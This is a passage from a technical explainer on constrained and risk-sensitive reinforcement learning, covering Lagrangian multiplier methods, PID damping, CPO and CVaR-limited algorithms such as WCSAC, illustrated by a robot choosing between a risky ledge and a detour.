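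$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the expected discounted cost is the sum of $x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ divided by $1-\gamma$. A designer who knows the transition probabilities $P$ and the starting probabilities $\mu_0$ can therefore search over visits instead of policies:

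$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

The second line is bookkeeping: the agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from somewhere. Everything is linear in $x$, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, write the program out and credit it to Altman's 1999 book. To recover the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

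$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

If the budget in the ledge example is lowered from 25 to 5, an agent that crosses the ledge in every episode no longer complies. The optimisation problem has one unknown, the share $x$ of episodes in which the agent takes the ledge. The agent maximises its average reward, $10x+6(1-x)$, subject to $9.5x\le 5$. It does so by taking the ledge in about 53% of episodes, for an average reward of 8.1.

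The full program needs known transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, neither of which is available for a robot that sees the warehouse through a camera.

### Replacing the limit with a price

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ turns the limit into a price per unit of cost. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big).$$

With $\lambda \ge 0$ fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, because the term $\lambda d$ is a constant. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. If a policy is within the budget, its average cost minus $d$ is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Each $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between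 the lowest of these bounds and that best reward.

On the ledge,

$$D(\lambda)=\max\{\,10-4.52\lambda,\ \ 6+5\lambda\,\}.$$

The first term is the score for always taking the ledge, and the second is the score for always taking the detour. The bound is 10 at $\lambda=0$ and 11 at $\lambda=1$. Its lowest value, 8.1 at $\lambda=0.42$, matches the answer from the linear program, so the gap is zero. If the agent could not randomise, the best policy within the budget would be the detour, with a reward of 6, and the gap would be 2.1.

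*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for discounted problems in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). A budget of zero violates Slater's condition because expected cost can't be negative. The theorem doesn't follow directly from the usual theory of convex problems, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy.

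The proof uses occupancy measures, which count a policy's visits. Let $P(d)$ be the best reward under a budget $d$. Take the best policies for two budgets, say 2 and 8, and average their occupancy measures. Borkar showed in 1988 that this average is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Cost and reward are linear in visits, so this policy costs at most 5 on average and its reward is halfway between the other two. The best policy for a budget of 5 earns at least that much. $P$ is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the duality gap is zero.

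On the ledge, $P(d)=6+0.42\,d$ up to a budget of 9.5, and stays at 10 beyond that. The best multiplier is the slope of this curve, which is the extra reward gained from one more unit of budget. A designer who sets $\lambda$ by hand has to guess that slope, whereas people can debate a budget directly in units of cost. Paternain and colleagues consider tuning such weights potentially as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

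The theorem equates two numbers, but the correct multiplier alone doesn't lead the agent to the 52.5% mixture. When the multiplier is exactly 0.42, the ledge, the detour and every mixture of the two have the same score.

A neural network can also reopen the gap, because it cannot represent every policy. Suppose that some setting of its weights matches any given policy to within $\zeta$ in every state, adding up the differences in probability over all actions. Paternain and colleagues show that the lowest bound then falls short of the true optimum by at most

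$$(B_r+\lambda_\zeta B_c)\,\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the reward and cost of one step and $\lambda_\zeta$ is the best price for a slightly tighter budget. With $\gamma=0.99$ the last factor is $100\,\zeta$. They concede that most networks in use don't qualify for a small $\zeta$, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If the ledge and the detour were two narrow gaps in a wall, a robot that drew its steering angle from a single bell curve could not split its trips between them without often hitting the wall.

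### The two updates

In practice an algorithm learns the policy and the price together. After each batch of episodes, with average cost $\hat C$, it updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\big[\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big]_+ ,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The price rises when the batch was over budget and falls when there was slack.

The policy update uses advantages. The advantage of an action is its expected future total minus the policy's average from the same state. With $A_r$ for reward and $A_c$ for cost, the policy moves in the direction

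$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)\big)\big],$$

which makes an action more likely when its combined advantage is positive. If the agent takes the ledge half the time, its average reward is 8 and its average cost 4.8. The ledge then has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 4.8. At a price of 0.3 the combined advantage is about +0.6 and the ledge becomes more likely. At 0.5 it is about −0.4 and the ledge becomes less likely.

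Paternain and colleagues first analyse a version that trains the policy almost to completion before each multiplier update. They prove that it gets close to the optimum if training always comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current multiplier. That assumption is hard to check for a neural network. They tested the method on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished with an exact planner and shrank more slowly with a single learning step per multiplier update.

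Most practical algorithms alternate small updates to the policy and the multiplier, and change the multiplier more slowly. Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), from Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor in 2018, works this way and trains one critic on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep separate critics for reward and cost, because a combined critic becomes out of date as soon as $\lambda$ changes. They also divide the policy objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't cause enormous policy updates.

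Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a common choice for the policy update. It collects a batch of episodes, takes several learning steps on them, and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected them. Let $w$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO-Lagrangian maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w\,A_\lambda,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A_\lambda\big)\Big],\qquad A_\lambda=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}.$$

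Clipping holds the ratio between, typically, 0.8 and 1.2. Once an attractive action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further earns nothing until the next batch. (Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately.)

Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja and colleagues in 2018, reuses stored experience from earlier policies, so it needs fewer new episodes. It also pays the agent a bonus for randomness, or entropy, which keeps the agent exploring. In SAC-Lagrangian, the policy maximises

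$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Q_1,Q_2)(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are two reward critics, $Q_c$ is the cost critic and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Taking the lower reward critic guards against overestimating reward. The same trick would be a mistake for cost, where the dangerous error is to guess too low. The multiplier update also needs care, because averaging the stored costs would measure old policies. It has to use recent episodes or the cost critic's prediction for the current policy.

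### Why the cost oscillates

Suppose the ledge agent finds the best route for each value of $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes, with $\lambda$ starting at 0 and $\eta=0.02$. Each round on the ledge costs 9.5, which is 4.5 over budget, and raises $\lambda$ by 0.09. After five rounds $\lambda$ is 0.45 and the agent switches to the detour. A round there is 5 under budget and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.10, to 0.35, so the agent goes back to the ledge. It keeps switching between the two routes indefinitely. Over many rounds it takes the ledge 52.5% of the time, which is the optimal share, but each individual policy is either over budget or needlessly cautious.

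This explains why many convergence proofs concern a mixture policy, which picks one of the saved policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that such a policy requires storing every version from training and meets the budget only on average over the random pick. If a company picked one saved policy at random for each robot and never changed it, about half its robots would have a mean cost of 9.5.

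Smaller policy steps don't solve the problem. Stooke and colleagues describe the plain multiplier as an integral controller, since it adds up all past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost returns to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost keeps falling.

Their equations show how bad this can be on the ledge. Let the share $x$ follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, so that $\dot x=4-9.52\lambda$, and let the price follow $\dot\lambda=\eta\,(9.52x-5)$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

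$$\ddot x=-9.52^2\,\eta\,(x-0.525).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. As long as $x$ stays between 0 and 1, the share swings above and below 52.5% forever.

### Adding friction

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose comes from engineering, where PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers run everything from ovens to aircraft. After each batch their algorithm sets

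$$\lambda=\big[K_P\,(\hat C-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,(\hat C-\hat C_{\text{prev}})_+\big]_+ ,$$

where $I$ is the running sum of past violations, never allowed below zero. With $K_P=K_D=0$ this is the plain multiplier. The proportional term raises the price as soon as the cost is over budget and lowers it as soon as the cost is under. In the spring equation it adds a force opposed to the motion, $-9.52^2K_P\,\dot x$, so the swings die out. The derivative term raises the price while cost is increasing, even within the budget.

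Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards. In most of the environments, the plain multiplier produced oscillations or an overshoot that settled slowly. For a four-legged robot at budgets from 50 to 200, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. A much larger $\eta$ also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues chose the three gains by hand. Scaling all rewards by 10 makes the right multiplier 10 times larger, so the gains would normally need retuning. They avoided this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

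Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, consider PID too sensitive to its gains. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) lumps everything unmodelled, such as noise and the changing policy, into one disturbance, estimates it, and cancels it. It also replaces the fixed budget with a target $b(t)$ that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to $d$. With $e=\hat C-b$, the price is

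$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\!\int\! e\,dt-\ddot b .$$

If $b$ stays at $d$, this is a PID rule, so in practice ADRC adds the moving target and a procedure that adjusts $\omega$ during training. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost exceeded its limit on two simulated driving tasks. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO. DDPG and TD3, like SAC, reuse stored experience.

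| Algorithm | Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row, though it made little difference to DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. The moving target matters most. For PPO on RacecarGoal, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, while removing the adjustment of $\omega$ raised it to 54%. ADRC still seems to need tuning, despite the claim that it ends the search for good settings. In the same task, changing $k_p$ from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though every setting had a lower rate than PID's 79%.

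Some violations are unavoidable when a policy's expected cost exactly equals its budget. An agent with the optimal mixture on the ledge slips in 5% of episodes. In a batch of 100 episodes, it has a 38% chance of slipping more than five times, which puts the measured average cost above the budget of 5 even though the policy complies. This noise can't explain violation rates of 70% or 80%.

### A last policy that settles

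Techniques from control engineering damp the oscillations but don't guarantee that the final policy is good. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy, called the last iterate, converges for a modified algorithm. They illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions, one that earns reward and one that satisfies the constraint. The best policy mixes them 30 to 70. A standard method oscillates around this mixture, while theirs converges to it.

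Their main change is an entropy bonus, like the one in SAC. On the ledge, with a bonus of weight 1 at the fork, the best policy for a price $\lambda$ takes the ledge with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-9.52\lambda)}} .$$

With the bonus, a multiplier of 0.41 makes the agent take the ledge 52.5% of the time. Raising the multiplier to 0.45 reduces this share to 43%, whereas without the bonus the same increase would have moved the agent entirely to the detour. Each multiplier has exactly one best policy, so finding the right multiplier also finds the right mixture. However, the bonus rewards randomness everywhere, including places where one action is plainly best. Making the bonus smaller reduces this distortion, but it also brings back the abrupt change from one route to the other. Lu and colleagues also shrink the multiplier slightly at each update, so that the effect of old errors fades.

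If the algorithm solves the policy problem accurately before each change to the multiplier, the number of policy updates needed to bring the error in both reward and cost down to $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. With only one policy update per multiplier change, it grows as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, provided that the first policy is already close to the best one for the starting multiplier. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as many updates, compared with 4 times as many when each policy problem is solved accurately. Earlier proofs for the single-update case showed slower convergence or needed stronger assumptions, such as a nonzero chance of starting in every state.

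The results cover policies stored as tables and simple policies built on fixed features. Lu and colleagues ran their tests in environments with 21 and 25 states and left neural networks to later work. The theory therefore explains why an entropy bonus should help SAC-Lagrangian settle, but does not guarantee that it will.

### Leaving a margin

The final policy in these theorems may still be over budget by up to a multiple of $\epsilon$. Bai and colleagues avoid this by tightening the constraint by a margin chosen to cover the algorithm's own error. They prove that the resulting policy satisfies the original constraint and is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, using a number of samples that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. The best earlier guarantee of zero violation needed $1/\epsilon^5$. The algorithm averages occupancy measures instead of policies, so it ends with one policy and doesn't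 have to store the rest. It requires a finite set of states and a simulator that can be started from any of them.

"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost stays within the budget, but single episodes can still exceed it. The multiplier measures how much reward is lost for each unit the budget is reduced. In the ledge example it is 0.42, so aiming for an expected cost of 4.5 instead of 5 lowers the reward from 8.1 to 7.9. Aiming for 2.5 lowers it to 7.05 and reduces the chance that a batch of 100 episodes averages more than 5 from 38% to 4%.

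### Limiting the step instead

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, applies the budget directly at each update instead of slowly learning a Lagrange multiplier. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget and that lie within a trust region around the old policy. The trust region caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies at a small number $\delta$. An agent that takes the ledge in 30% of episodes would take it more often over several updates, until its estimated cost reached 5.

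The cost estimate comes from states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. CPO's guarantee bounds the resulting error. If $J_c$ is the expected discounted cost, an exact update satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost advantage that the new policy causes in any one state. A smaller trust region means a smaller possible violation. In numbers the guarantee is weak. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$, so even an $\epsilon_c$ of 0.1 would permit an excess of 140.

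CPO's guarantee applies to every update, while the theorems about multipliers concern the end of training. This difference matters for a robot that learns in a real warehouse. In practice, though, CPO approximates the update and needs a time-consuming search to check each step. Stooke and colleagues, who include two of CPO's inventors, report that simple Lagrangian algorithms performed as well as CPO or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

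### The same mean, a different tail

CPO shares one weakness with all the multiplier methods, which is that the cost advantage, the multiplier and the batch average all describe mean cost. If every crossing of the ledge had a cost of exactly 9.5, instead of 9.5% of crossings having a cost of 100, none of these updates would change on average. With a budget of 5, the optimal policy slips in 5% of its episodes, and each slip has a cost of 20 times the budget.

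Defenders of the average limit can reply that a lower budget shrinks the tail too. When costs are never negative, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

Keeping the mean below 2.5 therefore guarantees that the worst tenth of episodes average at most 25. In the ledge example, a mean budget of 2.5 and a CVaR limit of 25 yield the same policy, which takes the ledge in 26% of episodes. A low enough mean also enforces a chance constraint, because $\mathbb{P}(C>d)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/d$. A designer can keep the simple algorithm, measure the tail after training, and lower the budget until the tail is acceptable.

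The reply works for the ledge because the only cost there is a rare accident. Suppose there is also a gravel path that wears the wheels, with a cost of exactly 10 on every trip and a reward of 9. The average cost of its worst tenth of trips is also 10, so a CVaR limit of 25 would let the robot take it every time, while a mean budget of 2.5 would allow it on at most a quarter of trips. Compared with the detour, the gravel gives 0.30 of extra reward per unit of mean cost and the ledge gives 0.42, so the multiplier steers the robot back to the ledge.

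## The case for limiting the average cost of the worst episodes

A mean budget of 2.5 keeps the average cost of the worst tenth of the robot's episodes at 25, but the robot then earns a reward of only 7.05 and slips in 2.5% of episodes. If the designer limits that worst-tenth average to 25 directly, the robot can take the gravel path in 82.5% of episodes and the ledge in 17.5%. The reward then rises to 9.2 and slips fall to 1.7% of episodes, while the worst-tenth average stays at 25. This CVaR limit counts wheel wear only in the worst tenth of episodes, whereas the mean budget counts it in all of them.

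The CVaR limit also depends on the size of a disaster, whereas a chance constraint does not. Meeting the CVaR limit guarantees that the chance constraint at the same level is met, usually with a margin. If costs follow a bell curve and the worst tenth of episodes average exactly $d$, about 4% of episodes exceed $d$, while the chance constraint allows 10%. The CVaR limit is therefore stricter than necessary for a designer who cares only about keeping that share within 10%.

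### Coherence

CVaR also has the properties that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 for any sensible measure of risk. They called a measure $\rho$ coherent if it meets four conditions for all random costs $X$ and $Y$:

- Monotonicity: if $X$ never exceeds $Y$, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost $k$ adds exactly $k$ to the risk, $\rho(X+k)=\rho(X)+k$.
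- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number, so the choice of units doesn't matter.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$, so combining two risks never creates more risk than the two had separately.

VaR meets the first three conditions but can fail the fourth. Suppose a trip crosses two ledges, each with a 9.5% chance of a slip, and the robot carries on after a slip. The VaR at 10% is 0 for each ledge. The chance of at least one slip on the trip is 18.1%, so the VaR of the whole trip is 100. An engineer who checked each ledge separately would approve both, even though the whole trip fails the same check. The CVaR is about 95 for each ledge and 109 for the trip, which is less than the two ledges' total of 190.

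Subadditivity lets a designer divide a budget. If collisions have a CVaR of at most 15 and wheel wear has a CVaR of at most 10, their total cannot have a CVaR above 25. The mean and the highest possible cost are also coherent, so coherence is an argument against chance constraints, but the case against limiting the mean has to rest on the costs of the worst episodes.

### Three variables to learn

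Chow and colleagues turned the CVaR limit into a learning algorithm by putting the threshold formula for CVaR inside a Lagrangian. They minimise a cost where the robot maximises a reward. In the robot's terms, with $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]-d\Big).$$

The algorithm raises $L$ by changing the policy and the threshold $\nu$, and lowers it by changing the multiplier $\lambda$. The Lagrangian for a limit on average cost over all episodes has the same variables except $\nu$.

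For the threshold, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\nu}=-\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(C\ge\nu)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

After a batch of $N$ episodes, the algorithm counts how many cost at least the threshold $\nu$. If their share is larger than $\alpha$, the threshold rises, and if it is smaller, the threshold falls. The threshold settles at the VaR, where the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes begins. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0, the threshold stops moving and can become out of date. A wrong threshold only makes the estimated CVaR too high, so the error is on the safe side. If the estimate is above the limit $d$, the multiplier rises and the threshold starts moving again.

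The policy gradient relies on a standard identity. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out when we differentiate by $\theta$. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big(R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,(C-\nu)^+\Big)\Big].$$

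The agent can estimate this from sampled episodes alone. Training makes the actions in each episode more likely in proportion to the episode's reward, minus a penalty if its cost was above the threshold. With $\alpha=10\%$ and a threshold near 0, the penalty for a slip on the ledge is $1{,}000\,\lambda$, compared with $100\,\lambda$ under a limit on average cost.

The multiplier follows the violation, as before:

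$$\lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda+\eta\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N(C_i-\nu)^+-d\Big)\Big]_+ .$$

The threshold is updated fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The threshold has to keep up with the policy because the bracket in the Lagrangian equals the CVaR only when $\nu$ is the current VaR. The multiplier has to stay nearly constant while the policy learns. All three step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of each slower one to the next faster one goes to zero. Step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ at round $k$ would satisfy the conditions.

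Under these conditions, Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy with probability 1. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a maximum episode length and at least one policy strictly within the limit. Small changes cannot improve a locally optimal policy, but a very different policy might be better.

They also give actor-critic versions, which update the policy at every step instead of waiting for episodes to finish. In these versions, the state includes how much more cost can accumulate before reaching the threshold.

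### A buyer and an advertiser

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on a problem in which a buyer has 20 steps to accept a price. The price doubles or halves at random at each step, and the buyer pays a small charge for waiting. The buyer wants a low average cost, with the worst 5% of episodes averaging at most 3. For comparison, they trained policies with no limit and policies with a chance constraint, which allows at most 5% of episodes to cost 3 or more.

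| Algorithm | Limit | Mean cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient | chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

The last row supports the argument about severity. That policy meets its chance constraint, with a VaR of 2.30, yet its worst 5% of episodes have higher costs than those of the actor-critic with no limit. The policy-gradient version of the chance constraint does not have this problem, so a chance constraint allows the problem but does not always cause it.

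All three CVaR figures under a CVaR limit or policy-gradient chance constraint are also well below 3, so those buyers gave up average performance unnecessarily. Chow and colleagues attribute the slack under the CVaR limit to local optima. They point out that a combination of the cautious policy and the unrestricted one would meet the limit exactly and have a lower mean cost than the cautious policy. One such combination chooses between the two policies at random, in the right proportion.

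Their other experiment used a simulator built from a company's website data. The agent chose which advertisements to show a user over 15 steps, and had to keep the average clicks of the worst 5% of users at 0.12 or more. The reported figures satisfy the limit, but they can't be averages over the worst 5%. One policy averages 0.287 clicks per user, so more than 60% of users never click and the average for the worst 5% must be zero, but the reported value is 0.126. That value fits the average over everyone except the best 5%, which suggests that the experiment used the confidence level the wrong way round.

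### A critic for the tail

Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled episodes for the buyer, which is far too many for a physical robot. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, estimate the tail with a critic instead. Their Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic is SAC-Lagrangian with the Gaussian cost critic described earlier, whose CVaR estimate $\Gamma(s,a)$ is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. This estimate replaces expected cost in the losses for the policy and the multiplier:

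$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\lambda\,\Gamma(s,a)\big],\qquad J_\lambda=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,(\bar d-\Gamma(s,a))\big].$$

Here $Q_r$ is the reward critic, $\beta$ is the weight of the entropy bonus and $\bar d$ is the discounted budget. Minimising $J_\lambda$ raises the multiplier when the estimated CVaR is above $\bar d$. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the variance term and reduces the method to SAC-Lagrangian.

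The Gaussian estimate is not coherent when costs don't follow a bell curve. Suppose one action costs 100 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, while another always costs 100. The formula estimates the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes as about 150 for the first action and 100 for the second. The critic would therefore rate the second action as less risky even though the first never costs more, which violates monotonicity.

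The losses also differ from a limit on the whole episode. They average $\Gamma$ over states stored from past experience, so low predictions in many safe places can offset a high one beside a hazard. In the follow-up paper, Yang and colleagues argue that this is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and workable in practice otherwise. They convert the budget by assuming that cost builds up evenly over an episode. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, a budget of 15 becomes a discounted budget of 1.5. Ten steps inside a hazard at the start of an episode are within the original budget, but their discounted cost is 9.6, more than six times the converted budget.

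The 2021 tests used a Safety Gym task in which a robot starts at a random position and drives to a goal past one hazard. Each step inside the hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 15. Yang and colleagues trained three policies per method and ran each policy 100 times.

| Method | Limit applies to | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
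| SAC-Lagrangian | mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC | worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC | worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC | worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Like the ledge policy, SAC-Lagrangian satisfies the mean limit, but nearly all its cost comes from the worst tenth of runs. Those runs have an average cost of 141.8, more than twice the worst-tenth average for the policy trained with no limit. Only the version of WCSAC with a limit on the worst tenth brings this average below 15, and it has the lowest reward in the table. The worst tenth is only 30 of 300 runs from three trained policies, so one bad policy could account for much of the 141.8.

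### From a bell curve to quantiles

The follow-up paper adds a version of WCSAC that takes $\Gamma$ from an implicit quantile network and keeps the same losses.

Yang and colleagues compared the two critics on three Safety Gym tasks, this time with ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. In CarButton, a car-like robot has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. The budget for both is 25.

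| Critic | Limit applies to | PointGoal: mean cost | PointGoal: worst half | PointGoal: reward | CarButton: mean cost | CarButton: worst half | CarButton: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | mean | 40.4 | 61.2 | 23.1 | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian | worst half | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Quantile | mean | 23.4 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| Quantile | worst half | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

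Only the quantile critic with the tail limit keeps the average cost of the worst half of episodes within budget, and it also does so on the third task. However, much of the improvement comes from changing the critic. With the Gaussian critic, even the mean cost is well over the limit, and switching to the quantile critic brings it within budget. The fair test of the tail limit is therefore between the two quantile rows, where it cuts the worst-half average by about a fifth on PointGoal and over a third on CarButton, but also cuts reward by 40% and 54%.

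These results cover the worst half of episodes, so they don't show how well the method controls rarer disasters, such as the worst hundredth. Yang and colleagues don't prove that the method converges, and they note that it cannot guarantee safety during training. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues extend the approach to teams of agents, with CVaR limits on their joint cost.

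### Tail limits inside a trust region

In 2022, Dohyeong Kim and Songhwai Oh published Trust-region CVaR, which combines tail limits with the small, constrained updates of CPO. It uses data from the old policy to derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR. The method assumes that future cost follows a bell curve, so it has to predict how an update will change the mean and variance. Within the trust region, it replaces the bound with a differentiable approximation, then looks for the best update that keeps this approximation within the limit.

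CVaR-CPO, from Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues in 2024, starts from the threshold formula. With $\nu$ fixed, the limit requires the average overshoot to be at most $\alpha(d-\nu)$. This is an ordinary limit on the average of a new cost, incurred at the end of the episode. CPO can enforce it if the state records the cost accumulated so far, and CVaR-CPO estimates the overshoot from quantiles of future cost. Because the formula divides the overshoot by $\alpha$, an error in the predicted overshoot becomes ten times as large in the CVaR of the worst tenth, and CPO's guarantee was already loose for the mean.

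### Letting real episodes set the price

In WCSAC, the multiplier depends on the critic. Keswani and colleagues argue that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent keeps violating the limit. In the Gaussian runs on PointGoal and CarButton, for example, Yang and colleagues report that the multipliers soon settled at a small value, apparently because the critic misclassified unsafe policies as safe.

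Safe Langevin SAC uses its implicit quantile critic to train the policy, but it sets the multiplier from the measured costs of recent episodes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(\text{recent episodes})-d\big)\Big).$$

These are undiscounted totals, so the budget needs no conversion. "Langevin" refers to the random noise added to the updates of several reward critics. The noise keeps the critics different from one another and helps them avoid solutions that generalise poorly. When Keswani and colleagues added the same noise to the cost critic, it destabilised the tail estimates, so they left it out.

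The new multiplier rule corrects only one of the critic's two roles, because the policy still depends on the critic's predictions to avoid costly actions. The 32-quantile critic described earlier, which learned the ledge one step at a time, predicted zero cost everywhere. With that critic, real slips would raise the multiplier without limit, but the policy would keep using the ledge because its penalty, the multiplier times the predicted tail cost, would still be zero.

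Keswani and colleagues tested the method on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, using five training runs and 30 test episodes. It had the lowest mean cost in seven tasks, counting one tie at zero, and the highest reward among policies within budget in four. Its reported mean cost was below 25 in all ten tasks, but the results table has no figures for the worst episodes. The algorithm is supposed to limit the average cost of those episodes, which can exceed 25 even when the mean over all episodes is below it.

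The means allow a partial check because CVaR is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$. A mean of 2.5 or less therefore keeps the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 25. Three tasks meet this condition, with means of 0, 0 and 2.4. The hopping robot's mean of 12.5 does not, and its cost varied by about 23 between training runs. In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1, Safe Langevin SAC had a lower average cost than the other methods, but no method met the limit.

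### Weighting every quantile

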